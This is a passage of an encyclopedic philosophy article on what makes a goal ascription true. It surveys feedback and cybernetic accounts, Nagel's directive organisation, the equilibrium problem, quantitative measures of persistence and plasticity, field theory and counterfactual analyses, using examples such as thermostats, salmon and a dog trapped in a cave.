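# Goal ascription and the normativity of goals: when a thing has a goal and not just a tendency

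## Goals, tendencies and functions: the terms and the cases

A goal ascription is a statement that a thing, or its behaviour, has an outcome as its goal. Examples are "the salmon is swimming upstream to reach the stream where it hatched" and "the missile is homing in to destroy the aircraft". Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have asked what makes such statements true. The question belongs to teleology, the study of ends, goals and functions, from the Greek *telos*, "end".

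A marble in a bowl, a thermostat and a woodpecker all tend towards an end state. The marble rolls back to the bottom whichever side it is pushed up. The thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees by switching the heating on when the air cools below that temperature and off when it has warmed. The woodpecker hunts for grubs, and if one trunk yields nothing it tries another. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, holds that people can easily tell that the woodpecker has a goal and the marble has none, even before they have a theory of why. The thermostat is harder to classify. Tugby, in *Teleology*, counts thermostats as arguably goal-directed, along with snake plants. One could just as easily reply that the 20 degrees is the householder's goal and that the thermostat only serves it.

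The marble returns to the same state as steadily as the thermostat and the woodpecker do, so steady return can't be what distinguishes them from the marble. The thermostat has one part that registers the temperature and another that acts on the reading, and the marble has nothing like either. The woodpecker also senses and responds. It may carry an inner record of what it is looking for, and it descends from birds that found enough to eat. It also benefits from being fed, whereas the marble gains nothing by reaching the bottom. Philosophers have based accounts of goals on each of these differences.

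### The terms

A goal is an outcome that a thing or its behaviour aims at, not merely one that it brings about. A migrating salmon aims to reach its home stream; it also loses weight on the way, but weight loss is not part of its goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives goal ascriptions the standard form "the goal of x is y", where x is a behaviour or process in an organism (sometimes the whole organism) and y is an endpoint. Okasha has living things in mind, but the same form can be applied to thermostats and missiles, although it is disputed whether such ascriptions are ever literally true.

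A mere tendency is a disposition to end up in some state, without anything that makes that state a goal. Rivers, for example, tend to reach the sea. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) treats talk of this as the river's "goal" as a metaphor, because natural forces, not anything the water wants, explain the river's course.

A function is what a part or object is for, as the heart is for pumping blood. A derived purpose is one that a thing has only because its maker or user has a purpose. An alarm clock set for six has the purpose of waking somebody at six only because somebody wants to wake up then.

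The last term, standard of success, covers whatever determines which outcomes count as reaching a goal and which count as missing it. Blood clotting is an example that involves no mind. A clot at a wound stems the bleeding, but a clot elsewhere can block an artery, and a person whose blood fails to clot when it should can bleed to death. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) describes both the misplaced clot and the failure to clot as mistakes, without implying consciousness or intention. A clot in the wrong place is a mistake because of what clotting has to achieve for the animal.

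### Goal and function

Goals and functions are different, though in many cases the difference hardly matters. Okasha observes that if a bird dances to attract mates, it makes almost no difference whether we call this the function of the dance or its goal. But a coat peg has a function, holding coats, and pursues nothing. Tugby explains that pegs and fridge magnets perform functions when people use them in pursuing their own goals, but are not complex enough to show goal-directed behaviour by themselves. Parts of living things can also have functions without having goals. Okasha points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Any trait may have a function, but only activities, behaviours and processes can have goals.

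A goal can also exist without being a function. Tugby defends the view that an item performs a function when it contributes to some goal of a system. The system's overall goal may not contribute to anything larger, and then it is not a function. If an animal's overall goal is to survive, its heart and lungs have functions because they help it survive, but its survival need not serve any further goal.

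It is harder to say whether goal and function can differ when the same behaviour has both. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that they can, using an example that Okasha examines at length. Certain freshwater plankton change their depth during the day. According to Wright, the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Wright said that experiments with artificial lights could check the first claim. In an open lake, light and oxygen change together, so watching the plankton there cannot show which of the two they respond to. A lamp changes the light but not the oxygen. If the plankton follow the lamp, they are responding to light, whatever good the movement normally does them.

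Okasha corrects the biology. Light is the main cue for the daily movement, but steady oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit, and the leading candidate is escape from predators. *High-resolution in situ imaging reveals size-specific moonlight responses in zooplankton* (2026) supports this. It describes light as the primary trigger and says the accepted reasons for descending by day are to avoid predators that hunt by sight and to avoid harmful ultraviolet radiation. At night the animals come up to warmer and more productive water. For the open sea, *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche* (2022) reports that plankton commonly stay below the shifting depth at which light reaches a threshold intensity, and that they respond even to passing cloud. This differs somewhat from Wright's supposition that the animals hold the light constant, because an animal that stays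 below a threshold is keeping out of bright light. Further experiments would be needed to tell which description fits better.

Wright drew the general conclusion that a behaviour's function may either accompany its goal or follow from it. Okasha accepts only the first half of this claim. Suppose a behaviour *b* brings about a goal *g*, which in turn brings about a benefit *c*. If *c* helps the animal survive and reproduce, then so does *g*, by way of *c*, so *g* could equally well be called the function. Which link in such a chain we call "the" function is partly a matter of convention, and Okasha suspects the same is true of "the" goal. On this argument, goal and function have to differ only when the benefit accompanies the goal without being an effect of it.

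Oxygen would have met that condition. Predator avoidance meets it less clearly, because fish fail to see the plankton largely due to the dim water, and so the benefit looks more like an effect of reaching the goal. The corrected example is therefore weaker than Wright's original as proof that one behaviour can have a goal and a different function. It still shows that the two kinds of statement rest on different evidence. Evidence for the movement's goal comes from what the plankton respond to now, while evidence for its function, in the sense most biologists intend, comes from the advantage it gives them or gave their ancestors.

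Statements about goals and statements about functions also differ in what they apply to. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, then the swallow has that goal in flying south. But a part's function is not always a function of the whole. The heart's function is to pump blood, but we would not say that this is the person's function.

### Why goals became suspect

Many scientists came to distrust talk of goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reports four reasons the biologist Ernst Mayr gave for the controversy: such talk seemed to invoke a special life force, require causes that come after their effects, conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attribute minds to things that have none. The second reason applies when we say that a salmon swims upstream in order to reach its home stream. The arrival appears to explain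 the swimming, yet it comes later, so a future event seems to produce a present one. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, quoted in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, described the suspicion as a belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization".

The worry fails because a goal may never be reached. A salmon may swim for its home stream after the stream has dried up. It is still swimming in order to get there, but it never arrives, and an event that never happens cannot cause anything. Tugby makes the same point about functions with a knife that is for cutting but never cuts. A salmon that does reach its stream makes the same movements, and it would be strange to say that its arrival caused them when a present state of the fish caused them in the other salmon. In both fish the cause must lie in the present or the past. The argument requires only that goals are sometimes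 missed, and leaves open whether every goal can be missed.

When a person walks to the shop for milk, the familiar candidate for that earlier cause is an intention, which the person has before setting out and which moves their legs. For salmon and thermostats, the earlier cause is much less obvious, as is why it should count as directed at one outcome rather than another. Tugby grants that unfulfilled functions raise hard questions of this sort, but they are no longer questions about backward causation.

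Biologists wanted to keep describing behaviour by its ends without seeming to believe that the future causes the present. In a passage reproduced on an EPFL page, the biologist Colin Pittendrigh recalled colleagues who would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, to avoid saying that it came ashore to lay them. He thought this caution was misplaced, and in 1958 he proposed the word "teleonomic" for systems directed towards ends. In a letter to Mayr, quoted in Information Philosopher's *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, he explained that he rejected "teleology" because it implied that the end is "causally effective in the current operation of the machine".

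According to Hennig's *Teleonomy* (2011), Pittendrigh's proposal is useful because it separates describing a thing as directed towards an end from explaining the thing by that end. Somebody can observe that the turtle's crawl up the beach is directed towards egg-laying without saying what makes it so. Hennig also corrects the usual history on two points. The psychologist Floyd Allport was already using "teleonomic" in 1937, to describe people by the purposes they seem to be trying to carry out, and Aristotle never held the view of causes that Pittendrigh wanted to escape. Later writers gave the word so many senses that it no longer marks one clear distinction. It also never provided a way to tell which things are directed towards ends, so a biologist who calls the turtle teleonomic but not the marble still has to explain why.

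### What an account should do

A philosopher who offers such a reason must first get the clear cases right, counting the woodpecker as having a goal and the marble and the river as having none. This is hard because conditions loose enough to include the woodpecker tend to include the marble as well. The thermostat can't serve as a test at this stage because people already disagree about whether it has a goal. Okasha questions the whole procedure, on the grounds that the list of clear cases may owe more to how such processes strike human observers than to anything the processes share.

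An account should also identify which outcome is the goal. The woodpecker's pecking makes a noise, opens a hole, exposes a grub, fills a stomach and keeps a bird alive. Most people would choose the grub or the meal, and some fact should support that choice. In Tugby's example, a baby cries at night and the parents sleep through it. Neither the crying nor what followed shows whether the baby wanted milk, play or a cuddle, yet it seems that one answer should be right.

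Some goals are never reached. A missile that follows a decoy still had the aircraft as its target, so an account that identifies a thing's goal with the state it reaches would wrongly make the decoy the goal. Accounts of function must also allow for failure. In Tugby's example, a diseased heart and a wooden spoon both fail to pump blood, but only the heart is defective. Similarly, the missile has missed its target, whereas a marble that sticks halfway down a rough bowl has merely stopped.

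An account of goals must also show what they add to a causal explanation. They add nothing in the case of the river, but 1000-Word Philosophy holds that a psychological explanation of a person going to the refrigerator for food would be inadequate if it left out the goal. If the food were later moved to the cupboard, an onlooker could predict where the person would go from knowing the goal, but not from a record of the muscle movements on the first occasion. The marble's path can already be predicted from any starting point using the slope of the bowl and the force of gravity, so ascribing a goal to the marble adds nothing to the prediction.

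The main accounts fall into five families. The first identifies having a goal with self-correcting behaviour, in which a thing reaches the same end state by different routes and returns to its course after a disturbance. This often works by negative feedback, where a measured departure from a set value causes a change that reduces the departure. On the second, a thing has a goal because it contains a representation of the goal or a power directed towards it. The third, selection and design accounts, bases goals on what natural selection favoured or a maker intended. Mayr's view combines an inner cause with a history of selection, holding that natural selection produced a program inside the organism that encodes the endpoint and guides the process. The fourth, self-maintenance accounts, derives goals from the way some systems, especially living ones, keep themselves in existence by their own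 activity. The fifth is interpretivism, which holds that having beliefs and goals is being a system whose behaviour people can explain or predict well by ascribing them.

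## Goals as self-correcting behaviour

A homing missile turns when its target turns. An onlooker who knows nothing about its wiring or makers can tell from this what its goal is, and can check by moving the target again. In the mid-twentieth century, several scientists and philosophers based an account of goals on such behaviour. They held that a goal is an end state that a thing maintains or reaches with persistence (it returns to its course after a disturbance) and plasticity (it can arrive from different starting points or by different routes).

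The biologist E. S. Russell listed much the same signs of goal-directed behaviour in the 1940s, in a passage that the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* reproduces. An animal normally keeps acting until it reaches its goal, then stops. If one method fails, it may try another, so its goal varies less than its methods.

### Purpose in torpedoes and animals

The best-known version of the view that goals are self-correcting behaviour came out of wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between a present state and an intended one. With Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, he generalised the idea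 in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which argued that some machines have purposes in the same sense as animals do.

They studied things from outside, by relating what a thing does to what happens to it. They called behaviour active if the thing itself supplies the energy, as a swimming fish does and a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation to another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, and clarified it with the example of voluntary movement. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to their mouth, but doesn't choose which muscles to contract or in what order.

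Not every machine has a purpose of its own. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement has no final condition. A gun hits targets only if somebody aims it. A torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship does have such a purpose, because reaching the ship is part of how it works.

Negative feedback makes the vague definition more exact. The torpedo's present error, the angle between its heading and the source of the sound, moves its rudder, and the rudder's movement reduces the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled in this way. The old worry that goals require future events to cause present ones doesn't apply, since the error exists now. The description doesn't require a mind either, and it fits both a torpedo and a cat.

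The comparison also suggested an explanation for a medical symptom. A machine with badly damped feedback overshoots, corrects too hard and overshoots further the other way. Similarly, when patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Their account of purpose does more than relabel behaviour, because it yields a hypothesis about brain damage.

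### Nagel's definition

Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, R. B. Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 developed the idea into philosophical analyses. Nagel's is the most explicit. Tugby sets out its parts, and Nagel's example of the regulation of water in a mammal's blood shows what each part does.

S is the system, E its surroundings and G the candidate goal state. Here S is the mammal's water-regulating system and G is blood that is about 90% water. G has to be distinctive of the system, not just a state it happens to be in. A, B, C and so on are the parts of S that causally affect G. In Bedau's description of the case, these are the kidneys, which take water out of the blood, and the muscles, which release water into it. Each part has a state variable. For example, Ax might be the rate at which the kidneys remove water and By the rate at which the muscles release it. The overall state of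 S at a given moment consists of the values of all these variables.

Suppose that S is in G and one variable changes enough that S would leave G if the others stayed the same. Nagel called this a primary variation. For instance, the kidneys might speed up, which on its own would leave the blood too dry. S is directively organised towards G if the other parts then change in a way that leaves S still in G a little later, or on its way back. In the example, the muscles release more water. To cover outside disturbances, such as the animal taking a long drink, Nagel added a variable for the state of E and required S to compensate for changes in that too.

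A system can compensate for only a limited range of primary variations. A mammal's kidneys, for example, can't make up for weeks without water. Nagel treated the width of this range as the degree to which the system is directively organised. He also required the variables to be independent of one another, or "orthogonal", meaning that at any given moment, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others. Most of the later dispute is about this condition.

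The analysis has several strengths. It doesn't mention goals, aims or intentions, so it explains talk of goals without assuming any. It is testable, because somebody who suspects that G is the goal can disturb the system and see how it responds. Tugby points out that an observer can find a system's goal this way before knowing what any of its parts are for, so defining functions as contributions to goals isn't circular. The analysis can also apply to a system that nothing has yet disturbed, because Nagel sometimes wrote about what would have happened. For example, if there had been more water in the blood, the kidneys would have worked differently.

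### A heated room

A room with a heater shows how the definition works in numbers, and also where it gives out. Suppose that the heater does not simply switch on and off but runs harder the further the room is below 20 degrees. The temperature T then obeys

dT/dt = k(Tout − T) + g(20 − T)

where Tout is the temperature outside, k measures how fast heat leaks through the walls and g measures how strongly the heater responds. Let k be 0.1 and g be 0.9 per hour. The room stops warming or cooling when the two terms cancel, which happens at

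T = (k·Tout + 20g)/(k + g) = 18 + 0.1·Tout

So the room settles at 18 degrees when it is 0 outside and at 17 when it is −10.

Persistence is easy to find in the room's temperature. If it is 0°C outside and an open window cools the room to 12°C, the room warms to 15.8°C an hour after the window is shut and to 17.7°C after three hours. The temperature also shows plasticity, since it settles at 18°C whether it starts at 5°C or 19°C.

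We can also calculate Nagel's counterfactual. When it is 0 outside, the heater supplies 1.8 degrees of warming per hour. If the outside temperature dropped to −10 and the heater kept supplying 1.8, the room would cool to 8, but the heater's output rises to 2.7 and the room cools only to 17. The heater can compensate only over a limited range. If it can supply at most 3.6 degrees per hour, it reaches that limit when the outside temperature is −20 and the room is at 16. Below that, each further one-degree drop outside lowers the room temperature by a full degree.

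The room never reaches 20, which is a problem if the goal is whatever state the system returns to. The room's goal would then be 18 on one day and 17 on another, although nobody set the dial to either. The feedback definition handles this case better. The error that drives the heater is the shortfall from 20, so 20 is the goal, and the room falls a little short of it.

Now suppose the room has no heater but shares a wall with a tank of water so large that it stays at 20 degrees throughout the recording. Heat passes from the water to the air at a rate proportional to the difference in their temperatures, g(20 − T). If the wall conducts well enough, g is again 0.9 and the equation is the same as before, so the two rooms will produce identical temperature records, even with the window open. (The records would differ on a 30-degree day, because the tank would cool the room and a heater can't,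 but adding an air conditioner to the first room would make them match again.) Yet the second room is only settling, as a marble does, so temperature records alone are not enough to distinguish control from passive settling.

Other experiments can tell the two rooms apart. If somebody shines a warm lamp on the thermostat's sensor, the heater cuts out and the room goes cold, although the air was no warmer than before. The tank room has no sensor to warm. But this test depends on how the room works inside, so it cannot be part of a definition based only on the path of T.

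### The equilibrium problem

Bedau calls a system that tends towards a steady state or a state of rest an equilibrium system. Some of these, such as the water-regulating system, have goals, but a great many do not. The equilibrium problem is to find a condition that excludes those without goals, such as a marble in a bowl, which is nonetheless both persistent and plastic. Nagel wrote that if such things counted as goal-directed, the concept would cover nearly every process and would therefore distinguish nothing. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* reports his related observation that physicists can state even classical mechanics in teleological language, using principles on which a system follows the path that minimises or maximises some quantity.

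Nagel's remedy was to require that certain variables be independent of each other. When a marble is partway up the side of a bowl, the laws of motion allow only one value for the force that pulls it back. He contrasted this with a steam engine fitted with a Watt governor, whose two spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up and so narrow the steam valve. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. But it is unclear exactly which variables must be independent of which, and Bedau works through the possibilities using a series of unusual pendulums.

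Requiring that at least two independent variables govern a system correctly excludes the marble and a simple pendulum, but it is not enough to distinguish a goal from a tendency. If the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature, temperature joins gravity as a second independent variable. Air pressure does the same if the pendulum hangs from a balloon that rises and sinks with it, slightly changing the pull of gravity on the bob. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal. Almost every real pendulum meets some air resistance or has a string that stretches, so the condition excludes only idealized pendulums.

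A defender may answer that temperature and air pressure don't pull the bob back, so the requirement should be for two independent restoring forces. The kidneys and muscles supply two, but so do gravity and a magnet if the bob is steel and the magnet sits under its lowest point. The defender can exclude the magnetic pendulum by requiring the two forces to be coordinated, but this also excludes the blood system, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the water in the blood and coordinate with each other no more than gravity and magnetism do.

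Next, the defender can require that the forces disturbing the system be independent of the forces restoring it. All the pendulums fail this test, but so does a healthy kidney, because a working goal-directed system is one whose corrections match its disturbances. Nagel, replying to Andrew Woodfield, therefore made an exception for matches that the system's own structure brings about, as in the Watt governor. Bedau replies that the marble in the bowl also qualifies for this exception. If the bowl is broken, the marble no longer returns to the bottom, so the bowl's structure was bringing about the match just as the governor's does. The same is true of the tank room, which goes cold if the tank is drained.

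The last repair holds that the link between disturbance and correction in a marble is too simple and direct. In response, Bedau describes a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, hung from a balloon over an electromagnet and attached to the bob of a second pendulum, all inside a gravity-free chamber. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the rubber. The pendulum still has no goal, even though the links between disturbance and correction are now complex and indirect.

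He concludes that a system's internal causal workings never settle whether it has a goal, and that the marble lacks one because it doesn't benefit from returning. But the pendulums show only that independence and complexity are not enough. None of them has anything that registers how far the bob has swung and adjusts the pull accordingly. Traffic on the bridge changes the length of the rubber band, but not in response to the bob's position, so the series doesn't test the original idea of 1943.

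### Requiring feedback

Several later philosophers took up that idea, and Tugby presents it as one of the two main ways out of the equilibrium problem. On this proposal, a goal-directed system has something like a detector, and what it detects changes how the system behaves. The heated room meets this requirement but the tank room does not. Tugby thinks the proposal fits well with Nagel's condition, since it is hard to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables are not independent. Feedback may be the mechanism that makes them independent.

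The proposal needs an account of what detecting is. In the tank room, too, the flow of heat shrinks as the room approaches 20 degrees, and one could say that the dividing wall "detects" the difference. Rosenblueth and colleagues' distinction between active and passive behaviour offers a way to resist that description. The heater's warmth comes from fuel, and the sensor reading only controls its release, whereas in the tank room the temperature difference drives the flow directly. A detector, then, is a part whose state controls a flow of energy that it doesn't supply.

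Even so, nature can produce detectors by accident. Suppose a log lodges in the outlet of a mountain pond so that it floats up when the water rises, letting more out, and drops back when the water falls. The log regulates the water level as a float valve does in a cistern, and the weight of the pond, not the log, drives the water through the gap. Few people would say that the pond has the goal of keeping its level steady. For anyone who agrees, the pond is a counterexample to the feedback proposal, similar to Bedau's pendulums. A defender of the proposal can accept the pond as a modest case of goal-directedness, but that is a step towards treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

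The requirement may also exclude too much. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that signals from its eyes cannot reach its muscles in time to correct the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues class this strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be thought to require negative feedback. The two statements are consistent only if an earlier signal from the goal is enough, as when the snake sees the frog before it strikes. The better defence is probably to consider the whole hunt, which is self-correcting even though its last half-second is not, because a snake that misses can strike again. Goals that do not exist are a harder problem because they cannot send signals, and this has led some defenders of feedback towards inner representations.

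### Degrees of goal-directedness

The other way out is to count the marble as goal-directed. Braithwaite and Nagel both thought that persistence and plasticity come in degrees, so Tugby asks why they did not simply accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed to a lesser degree than a missile. The ball does correct for pushes, but only while it is in the bowl. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have been willing to count such simple things as goal-directed in 1950, when they gave a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples.

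Nagel's complaint that the concept would then distinguish nothing becomes much weaker. Almost every object has some weight, and the concept of weight is still useful for comparing them. But the comparisons have to be correct, and the width of the range of disturbances is a poor guide. Rain that falls almost anywhere in the Amazon basin ends up in the Atlantic, flowing round fallen trees and through new channels when old ones silt up. That range is enormous, yet there is no more reason to ascribe a goal to the river than to the marble. A sensible ranking would have to count how many different kinds of disturbance a thing can handle, or how different its responses are, and Nagel's definition contains no rule for counting kinds. A second problem, which Bedau notes, is that defective systems would then have the wrong goals, just as the missile would have had the decoy as its goal. A jammed thermostat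 that holds a room at 30 degrees would have 30 degrees as its goal.

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, put numbers on the two properties. They define persistence as

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

Here N is the number of moves a thing makes, G (not Nagel's G) is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would bring it closer by chance. On an open line, R is one half, so a thing that moves at random scores 0 and a thing that always moves closer to the goal scores 1.

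Their plasticity measure departs from Nagel's idea. On a line or a flat surface, even something moving at random will eventually arrive from any starting point, so arrival alone isn't evidence of a goal. They instead measure how much longer the path gets as the starting point moves further away. Plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of path length against starting distance, so a thing that always heads straight for the goal scores 1.

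Lee and McShea applied the measures to *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, using another laboratory's recordings of bacteria in a narrow channel. A chemical that attracts the bacteria was concentrated at one end and absent at the other. Each bacterium swims straight, tumbles into a random new direction and swims again. It does not steer, but it makes longer runs when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea checked each bacterium's position every half second. In one stretch of the channel, 14,510 of 27,803 moves (52.2%) went toward the chemical, which gives a persistence of 0.044. Most other stretches gave similar figures.

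The second subject was one person, who searched with a fingertip for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The person could move only along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid and did the task 40 times, always starting at the centre, with the source in different places.

| | Persistence | Slope of path length against distance | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, goal line nearer the weak end | about 0.04 in most of the channel | 1.40 | 0.71 |
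| *E. coli*, goal line nearer the strong end | about 0.04 in most of the channel | 1.99 | 0.50 |
| Human | 0.08 to 0.47, up to 12 grid units from the source | 5.67 | 0.18 |

One of Lee and McShea's two conclusions is that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and depends on circumstances. The human results support this fairly well. On average, the person began to feel the heat about four grid units (10 centimetres) from the source, and persistence was markedly higher inside that distance than outside it. For example, it was 0.44 at one to two units and 0.15 at five to six. The figures for the longest distances rest on very few moves, and the edges of the plate probably inflated some of the other figures.

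The other conclusion, that persistence and plasticity are partly separate capacities, is weaker. It rests on the bacterium scoring low on persistence and high on plasticity, while the person did the reverse. A thing that moves along a line in equal, independent steps, with a chance p of going the right way, needs d/(2p − 1) steps on average to cover a distance d. Its persistence is 2p − 1, and its plasticity is the same number if calculated from average path lengths. With p at 0.52, both would be 0.04. Real bacteria make longer runs in the right direction, which would raise the plasticity score somewhat. But Lee and McShea also used median paths, which hide the longest detours, and counted only bacteria that reached the goal line while they were being tracked. They see no reason to expect this selection to bias the slope, but a long detour can keep a bacterium from arriving in time, and there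 is more room for one when the bacterium starts further away.

The person's low plasticity is also partly an artefact of the task. Most of a long path was blind searching, before there was any heat to follow. And because the person had to keep to the grid lines while the starting distance was measured straight across, even a perfect searcher would often have scored below 1. Lee and McShea decline to rank the two species because the tasks were so different. Their thought experiment supports the idea of separate capacities better than the data do. In it, one person keeps edging towards a goal in tiny zigzags, which is persistent but inefficient, while another mostly drifts but occasionally makes a long dash straight for it, which is efficient but not persistent.

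Neither measure distinguishes the marble from things that have goals. If it sinks through thick syrup to the bottom of a bowl, every move brings it closer to the bottom by the shortest route the bowl allows. It scores 1 for persistence and about 1 for plasticity, far above the bacterium. Lee and McShea say that their scores cannot be used to decide whether a thing has a goal, and that they are meant for things people already agree are goal-directed. Anyone who thinks the marble is only slightly goal-directed needs a different scale.

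### Field theory

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock look for the source of persistence and plasticity outside the thing that has them, in what they call a field. A field, in their sense, is a physical structure that surrounds a smaller thing and can influence it wherever it goes. Their leading example in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea 2023) is the sea turtle, which finds its way back to the beach where it hatched by following the earth's magnetic field. The turtle is persistent and plastic because it never leaves the field, so it can correct its course if currents carry it away.

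The theory has three levels. The turtle is in the middle, the field is above it, and the nerves and muscles that let it respond are below. A thing's level depends on what it is compared with. A cell is part of the machinery of a tissue, but it is also a field for the molecules inside it. A field can therefore lie inside an organism. Babcock and McShea cite the biologist Michael Levin's experiments on flatworms, which they take to show that an electrical pattern across the body guides regrowing tissue. After an experimenter cuts off a worm's head and tail and alters the electrical state of what remains, the worm can grow back with a head at each end. It does so again after later cuts, although its genes are unchanged.

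A dung beetle that has made a ball of dung has to get away from the pile before another beetle steals it, and at night it uses the Milky Way to keep to a straight line. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles lost their direction. An explanation that mentioned only the beetle's nerves and muscles would leave out the sky, which the straight line depends on.

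Babcock and McShea use the word "field" very broadly. It covers the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic, which drive caribou towards places with fewer insects, and the sloping bank that leads rain into a lake. They also accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, though only minimally. By the same reasoning, the air in the tank room is goal-directed too. So the theory does not solve the equilibrium problem. It takes the second option and explains the ball's low degree of goal-directedness by the simplicity of the arrangement. Bedau's bridge-controlled pendulum is a reason to be wary of relying on simplicity in this way.

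The theory adds the point that many corrections depend on outside information, which is true and easy to overlook. This gives biologists something to look for when an animal's navigation puzzles them. But Babcock and McShea make the stronger claim that it is "always and only the field that directs". They also hold that goal-directedness always has its source outside the thing directed, which conflicts with accounts based on self-maintenance. They grant that a field is not enough by itself. A beetle can use the Milky Way to walk in a straight line, but most things under it, such as pebbles, take no guidance from it.

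The field also doesn't determine which outcome is the goal. The beetle uses the Milky Way to move away from the dung pile, but it could use the same stars to walk back. Each turtle seems to learn the magnetic character of its own beach when it hatches, so two turtles from different beaches could meet in the same stretch of ocean and swim off in different directions, each correcting its course by the same magnetic field. Both can use the field to locate themselves, but something in each turtle makes its own beach the goal.

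## Goals as inner representations or directed powers

Philosophers who explain a thing's goal by something inside it disagree about what that something is. Some identify the goal with what an inner state represents, others with the outcome that one of the thing's powers is directed towards. Both views are appealing largely because accounts based on behaviour deal poorly with goals that a thing never reaches.

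### Unreached goals

The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a dog stuck in a cave and pawing at the closed door. Suppose the door never opens, and the dog scrapes at the wood until it tires. The scraping fits the goal of leaving the cave, which seems the obvious one, but it fits equally well the goals of attracting the owner's attention, reaching food that the dog can smell outside, or catching a rat behind the door. The dog achieves none of these, so we can't tell from the outcome which one it was after.

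An onlooker who has seen many trapped dogs leave as soon as a door opened has good reason to think that this one wants to leave too. But some goals have no record of success. Tugby mentions scientists who search for an element that doesn't exist. No route leads to their goal, let alone several, so their search can't be plastic. The salmon whose home stream has dried up gets no feedback from it. The missile's behaviour wrongly suggests that the decoy is its goal, because it turns with the decoy just as it would have turned with the aircraft.

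If having a goal is just behaving in a certain pattern, and the dog's pattern fits three or four goals equally well, then there is no further fact about which of them the dog has, so the problem is more than a lack of evidence. Most people would say there is such a fact, even if nobody ever finds it out.

### What the dog would have done

The obvious repair is to consider what the dog would do if things were different. If the door had swung open or somebody had lifted the latch, the dog would have gone out. A dog that only wanted its owner's attention would have stayed. On this proposal, a thing's goal is the outcome it would bring about, persistently and by various routes, in circumstances that may never arise. Nagel sometimes wrote about the blood's water content in this way, and the proposal still explains goals without mentioning wants or intentions.

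The philosopher Lowell Nissen objected that such conditionals don't always match the goal. In Tugby's version, from *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), there is a deep freeze outside the cave. When the door opens, the dog feels the cold on its nose and decides to stay. The dog was pawing to get out, but it is false that it would have gone out if the door had opened. The paper collects similar cases, including one of Nissen's in which a person means to unlock a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating lock.

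The conditionals can also supply too many goals. In Scheffler's other animal example, a cat crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat would pursue a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go for a bowl of cream if somebody put one down. Both conditionals are true, so the analysis makes cream a goal of the cat's crouching, although the cat is waiting for a mouse.

A defender could say that the dog would go out if the door opened *and its goal did not change*. This deals with the cold, but the analysis now uses the word it was supposed to explain. Saying that the dog would go out "in ideal conditions" only hides the circularity. Nobody could list all the ideal conditions (no frost, no bear, no sprained leg and so on), and the only short way to say what they have in common is that nothing in them changes the dog's goal or keeps the dog from pursuing it. Frost isn't even a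 bad condition in itself, since it would be ideal for a dog that was pawing at the door because it was too hot.

Woodfield considered a different wording on behalf of the behavioural theorists, in which the dog would reach the outcome if there were no obstacles. If an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, this means that the dog would go out unless something stopped it. Tugby calls such a condition trivial. It would also give the dog every goal at once, since it is just as true that the dog would climb Everest unless something stopped it.

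The most promising version comes from a parallel debate about dispositions, such as fragility and solubility. A wire is live if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live before contact, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. David Lewis replied that we should consider only what would happen if the wire kept, for long enough, the inner property that makes it live. Tugby tries the same approach with goals. Suppose that, as the door opened, the dog kept the psychological and physical properties that had made it start pawing. Then the cold would not change the dog's mind, and the dog would go out.

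Tugby thinks this fails too, because something can frustrate a goal without changing anything inside the animal. He cites Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that tries to kill but regularly only wounds. Its inner state stays the same throughout, and wounding still counts as its goal according to the conditionals. Even when Lewis's condition helps, it does so by holding fixed a state inside the dog. If we could identify that state as the one directed at getting out, we would hardly need the conditional. Okasha likewise concludes from the whole debate that, although hypothetical behaviour may help somewhat, it is better to appeal directly to what is inside the system.

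### Representing the goal

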